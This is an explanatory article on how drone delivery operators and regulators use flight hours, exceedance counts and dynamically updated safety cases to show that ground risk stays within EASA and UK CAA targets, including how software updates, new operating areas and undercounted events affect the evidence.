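EASA's target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours, which most operators cannot prove directly. SORA splits the risk into how often the drone loses control and how often a loss of control kills someone. At SAIL III, the drone may lose control once in 1,000 hours, so meeting the target requires that fewer than one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone. Operators can test the rate of lost control by flying, but the estimate of deaths rests largely on population maps and models of what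 a falling drone does.

For the UK version of SORA, the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology* gives 30 failure-free hours for SAIL 1, 300 for SAIL 2, 3,000 for SAIL 3 and 30,000 for SAIL 4. These figures follow from the same formula.

A drone that meets the safety requirement can still fail such a test. If its true rate is one loss of control in 10,000 hours, a tenth of the rate SAIL 3 allows, it has a 26% chance of losing control at least once in 3,000 hours. A drone exactly at the SAIL 3 limit has a 5% chance of passing.

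The test hours also have to include difficult flying. EASA wants the tests to cover the whole planned operation and to assume that operators may use pilots with little experience. The UK guidance adds tests in which failures are caused deliberately, because a parachute or a backup controller might never activate in 3,000 uneventful hours.

### Which hours still count after an update?

The formula treats every hour as evidence about the same drone in the same conditions. A software update can make the drone different from the one already tested, so EASA requires the manufacturer to freeze the configuration before the test flights begin. A change during the campaign may invalidate hours already flown. After a failure that calls for a design change, the manufacturer has to find the root cause and may have to run extra tests before it resumes counting hours. In extreme cases, it has to restart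 the count from zero.

This fits badly with monthly updates. The fleet of twenty flies 4,800 hours in 30 days, which is enough for SAIL 3, but it would need about six months to fly the 30,000 hours that SAIL 4 requires. If every update reset the count, the fleet could never reach that total. Robots Expert, a Finnish company, told EASA that its methods of proof should be as light and fast as possible so that companies could release new software and hardware quickly.

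The company has a point, because a slow process can also delay safety fixes. But hours flown on the previous version cannot rule out a fault introduced by an update. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a bug that causes a crash every 100 hours on average. Before the new version has flown, the expected crash rate from such bugs is one in 10,000 hours, even if the previous version flew for a million hours without trouble. After the new version has flown 500 hours without a crash, the expected rate falls below one in a million hours. As with a staged release, rarer bugs take longer to rule out, and one with a particular trigger, such as the MK30's lidar fault, may not appear at all.

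The UK guidance warns that flight hours do not allow accurate analysis of some systems, including software. It recommends other methods, such as model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the software for behaviour that breaks a stated rule.

An operator can still count some flight hours from before an update if it shows that the update cannot affect the claim those hours support. For example, a new way of estimating delivery times should have no effect on the flight controls if the two are properly separated. Engineers can also replay logged decisions through the new version and account for every difference. Replay is a good way to check that the new version makes the same choices in familiar situations, but it can't test situations that aren't in the logs.

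Two methods from the University of York help identify which parts of the safety argument to reopen. AMLAS (2021) covers a machine-learning component, from its safety requirements and training data to its deployment. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system, including its behaviour outside its intended operating context. If a company retrains the software that recognises landing sites, it has to redo the argument about the data and the tests, but the argument about motor wear may still be valid.

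EASA excludes external services from its verification of the drone's design, so a change to a weather service does not invalidate the design hours. The operator still has to address the change in its safety case, because the drone may fly differently on different weather data.

#### Moving to a new city

Moving to a new city can break the link as thoroughly as changing the software. In the UK guidance, an operator approved at SAIL 2 flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, it may receive approval at SAIL 3 for areas with up to 5,000. The arithmetic is sensible because ten times as many people are at risk, but the evidence supports a loss-of-control rate ten times lower.

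All other operating conditions must stay exactly the same, and the operator must address any new hazards in the denser area through tests or analysis. Denser areas often have more cables, cranes and radio interference. If one garden in 50 has a low cable in the old suburb and one in five in the new one, the drone will meet cables ten times as often, and a risk estimate based on hours flown in the old suburb will be too low. The rate per cable encountered is perhaps the most useful figure to carry over, rather than the rate per hour.

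The UK CAA may also let operators combine their flight hours as evidence if they show that their aircraft, procedures and training are equivalent. EASA gives no automatic credit for the many hours drones have flown in its low-risk "open" category, because the operations are too different.

### Twelve exceedances in 40,000 hours

Since accidents are too rare to count, operators can count precursors, the more frequent events that sometimes lead to harm. Suppose a fleet records 12 exceedances in 40,000 flight hours, and one exceedance in 200 leads to harm. The estimated rate is

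(12 / 40,000) × (1 / 200) = 1.5 harmful events per million hours.

This method uses 40,000 hours of data to estimate a rate that would take millions of hours to observe directly, but both inputs are uncertain. The count of 12 exceedances would change if the fleet flew another 40,000 hours. Its 95% interval runs from 6.2 to 21, which puts the estimated rate between 0.8 and 2.6 per million hours.

The ratio of one harmful event per 200 exceedances is usually the weaker input. If it comes from a single harmful event among 200 exceedances, the 95% interval runs from about one in 7,900 to one in 36. With the exceedance rate held fixed, the estimate could range from 0.04 to 8 per million. Ten harmful events among 2,000 exceedances would give the same ratio, uncertain by about a factor of two either way. The fleet has had only 12 exceedances, so the ratio has to come from other fleets or from simulations,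 whose exceedances may differ in how dangerous they are.

An average can also hide the event that contributes most of the risk. Suppose 11 of the 12 exceedances were small wind drifts, which lead to harm one time in 1,000, and the other was a complete loss of position, which leads to harm one time in ten. The estimate becomes 2.8 per million, and 90% of it comes from the loss of position. Preventing the next loss of position would therefore reduce the risk much more than halving the number of drifts.

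#### The exceedances nobody counted

EASA notes that deaths almost never go unreported. Exceedances are easier to miss, because a drone can leave its route and return without anyone noticing. If the fleet had 24 exceedances but recorded only 12, the estimate doubles to 3 per million, provided the one-in-200 ratio came from complete records. If the ratio came from records that also missed half the harmless exceedances, the true ratio is one in 400 and the two errors cancel. An operator therefore shouldn't combine its own voluntary reports with a ratio from a fleet that logs every exceedance automatically.

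Judging operators by the number of exceedances they report rewards poor monitoring. An operator that installs a better monitor may see its reported exceedances double without any change in safety, while one with a broken monitor reports none. Comparisons between months or operators are fair only if the detection methods are the same.

Checking a random sample of flights does little to solve this. If an auditor finds no missed exceedances in 300 supposedly normal flights, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such flights contain one. But 40,000 hours of 15-minute flights is 160,000 flights, so nearly 1,600 could still contain a missed exceedance.

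Comparing two automatic records is more effective. Suppose the drones' own logs contain 12 exceedances, the traffic service's records contain 10, and 8 appear in both. The drones' logs contain 8 of the service's 10, or 80%, so the true total is probably about 12 / 0.8 = 15. Each record alone missed several, and both together missed about one. This estimate assumes the two records miss events independently. If both rely on the position the drone reports, they will miss the same navigation errors.

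### How flight data can update a safety case

A safety case can become false without an accident if nobody revises it. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe how this happens through "practical drift". Staff relax one precaution to save time, nothing goes wrong, and they relax another. Each uneventful month makes the changes seem harmless, while the margin for error shrinks. Similarly, Khatiri and colleagues say that a drone's design-stage assurance can become invalid when conditions change.

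Denney and Pai, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, attach measurements to the claims in the safety case. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the number of hours or operations over which the operator counts. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, also uses safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold. For the delivery fleet, they might look like this:

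| Claim in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Drones stay within their flight geography | No more than 6 exits in 10,000 flight hours |
| The boundary monitor detects every exit | No exit that appears only in the traffic service's records, in 10,000 flight hours |
| Drones fly only in winds they can handle | Wind above the limit on no more than 1 flight in 1,000 |
| Supervisors answer urgent requests in time | At least 57 of the last 60 surprise tests |

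#### A worked update

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway centreline. If the network fails, a backup should take over. The backup worked in 24 of 32 hypothetical tests before service, so its estimated reliability is 75%.

The airport then wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so the system waits longer before it switches to the backup. In the next 10 operations, the backup fails 4 times by the original standard. The update adds the old and new results together:

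(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%.

The same data also raise the estimate of how often runway markings are hard to see. With both changes, the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the original. A five-level safety table would show no change, because the risk stays in the same category. When the emergency brakes also act later, the estimated chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the approved target, even though no aircraft has left the runway at that point.

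The most important rule in the example is that the metric stays the same when the operation changes. If the airport had redefined a failure to match the later switch, it would no longer have counted some of the four failures.

The example also has weaknesses that a drone operator should avoid. A backup that was still 75% reliable would fail at least 4 times in 10 about 22% of the time, so the four failures are weak evidence that anything had changed. Denney and Pai's suggested threshold of no more than 2 failures in 10 would raise a false alarm for the same backup 47% of the time. The calculation also seems to count six operations where the backup had nothing to do as successes, because it counts poor markings only in the four operations where the backup failed. Operators should count only the occasions when a safeguard had to act.

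Adding old and new results together becomes dangerous when there are many old ones, because new failures barely change the estimate. With 2,400 successes in 3,200 tests, four failures in the next ten operations would leave the estimated success rate at 75%. After a software update, an operator should therefore give old results less weight or calculate the new version's success rate separately.

#### Use on real drones

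Denney and Pai have also worked on safety cases for drones. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) cites two of their papers, one from 2016 on drone flight operations and one from 2017, written with Clothier, on small drones. But no drone delivery company seems to have revised its safety case from flight data and published the figures. The closest thing in current rules is the British route from SAIL 2 to SAIL 3, which lets operators use flight experience to gain wider permission.

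Getting the data may be harder than doing the calculation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports that the project had difficulty obtaining enough useful data, and that data quality affects whether the model represents the system across its intended use. A delivery fleet collects plenty of data in calm weather but little in the rare conditions that matter most.

### Continue, restrict, ground or re-approve

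The operator needs a default response to each kind of exceedance because it must decide whether the next drone may take off before a full analysis is complete. It can relax that response as evidence arrives.

| Decision | When it is reasonable | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drone stayed in the contingency volume, the cause is known and the count is below its threshold | A log showing that the contingency action worked, and an inspection of the drone |
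| Restrict | The problem occurs mainly in a condition that the operator can detect and avoid | Exceedance rates inside and outside that condition |
| Ground | A fly-away, an unexplained loss of control or a monitor fault that other drones may share | A known cause, and a repair tested in the conditions that triggered it |
| Revise and re-approve | A claim in the safety case is false, or a count has passed its threshold | A new argument, the old data recounted under both definitions, and an independent review |

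Restrictions are attractive because they let most flights continue, but the data have to support them. Suppose 9 of the 12 exceedances happened in winds above 9 m/s, although the fleet flew only 8,000 of its 40,000 hours in such winds. The rate in strong wind is then 12 times the rate in lighter wind. If wind made no difference, at least 9 of the 12 would happen in strong wind only about once in 16,000 cases. A limit of 9 m/s would remove a fifth of the flying and three-quarters of the exceedances. If only 3 of the 12 had happened in strong wind, the limit would barely reduce the number of exceedances per flight hour.

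Operators can use the same data to set the fleet's threshold for exits. At 12 exits in 40,000 hours, they should expect 3 in the next 10,000. If 7 or more trigger a review, a fleet whose exit rate hasn't changed will trigger one by chance in 3.4% of such periods, or about once in five years. However, this threshold can be slow to detect a real increase. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 7 in only 39% of periods, and if it tripled, in 79%. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms. Since a review costs much less than a crash, operators should probably accept a few more false alarms.

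Redrawing the boundary needs particular care. If the operator moves the edge of the flight geography out by 10 metres, many exceedances will disappear even though the drones fly as before. The contingency volume and the ground risk buffer also have to move out, and may then cover a busy road. EASA already tells operators not to include areas they don't intend to use just to change which ground counts as adjacent.

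A revised design's SAIL determines how much outside scrutiny it receives. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. At level IV, EASA should issue a report verifying the design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners have. If the authority agrees, a delivery company at level III could therefore make a substantial change with little more than a new statement from its supplier.

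### Can operators explain bad events away?

A critic could object that constantly updating the safety case lets operators dismiss any bad event. Nearly every failure involves something unusual, such as a gust, a new employee or a worn connector, and operators can revise the safety case to treat the failure as an exception.

A drone that loses control exactly as often as SAIL III allows has a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without doing so. If its manufacturer could blame each failure on something irrelevant, make a pointless change and restart the test, the drone would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. If the hours already flown still counted after each failure, the drone would always pass eventually. This is why EASA wants to agree the root cause and the proposed changes with the manufacturer.

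Searching for explanations creates the same problem. An operator that tests 20 unrelated conditions, from temperature to the day of the week, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter at the usual 5% level, even if none does.

The best protection is to set the metrics, thresholds and counting periods before the flights and give a copy to the regulator or an auditor. The operator can still revise its explanation after an event, but it can't switch to a test that is easier to pass. The operator should also derive a testable prediction from each explanation. If strong wind caused most of the 12 exceedances, the fleet should have about 3 in its next 32,000 hours under the 9 m/s limit. The probability of eight or more would then be only 1.2%, so if that many occurred, the operator would have to withdraw the explanation and review the restriction again.

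The reviewer should not depend on income from the fleet and should have access to the raw logs, including those of flights the operator classed as normal. Such reviewers may be hard to find. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes a growing workload for aviation authorities and presents an assistant that finds and cites the relevant rules, leaving the conclusions to people. This could save reviewers time on paperwork, but they would still have to work out whether wind really caused the exceedances.

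Thresholds fixed in advance can also be too loose, especially at the start, when the operator has little flight data. No threshold covers a kind of failure nobody imagined. A reasonable compromise is to let flight data tighten the limits automatically, but require approval from someone outside the company for any change that loosens a limit or removes an event from the count.

The critic's objection applies at least as much to a safety case that never changes. Nobody has to compare bad events with the original claims, so the owner doesn't need to explain those events away.
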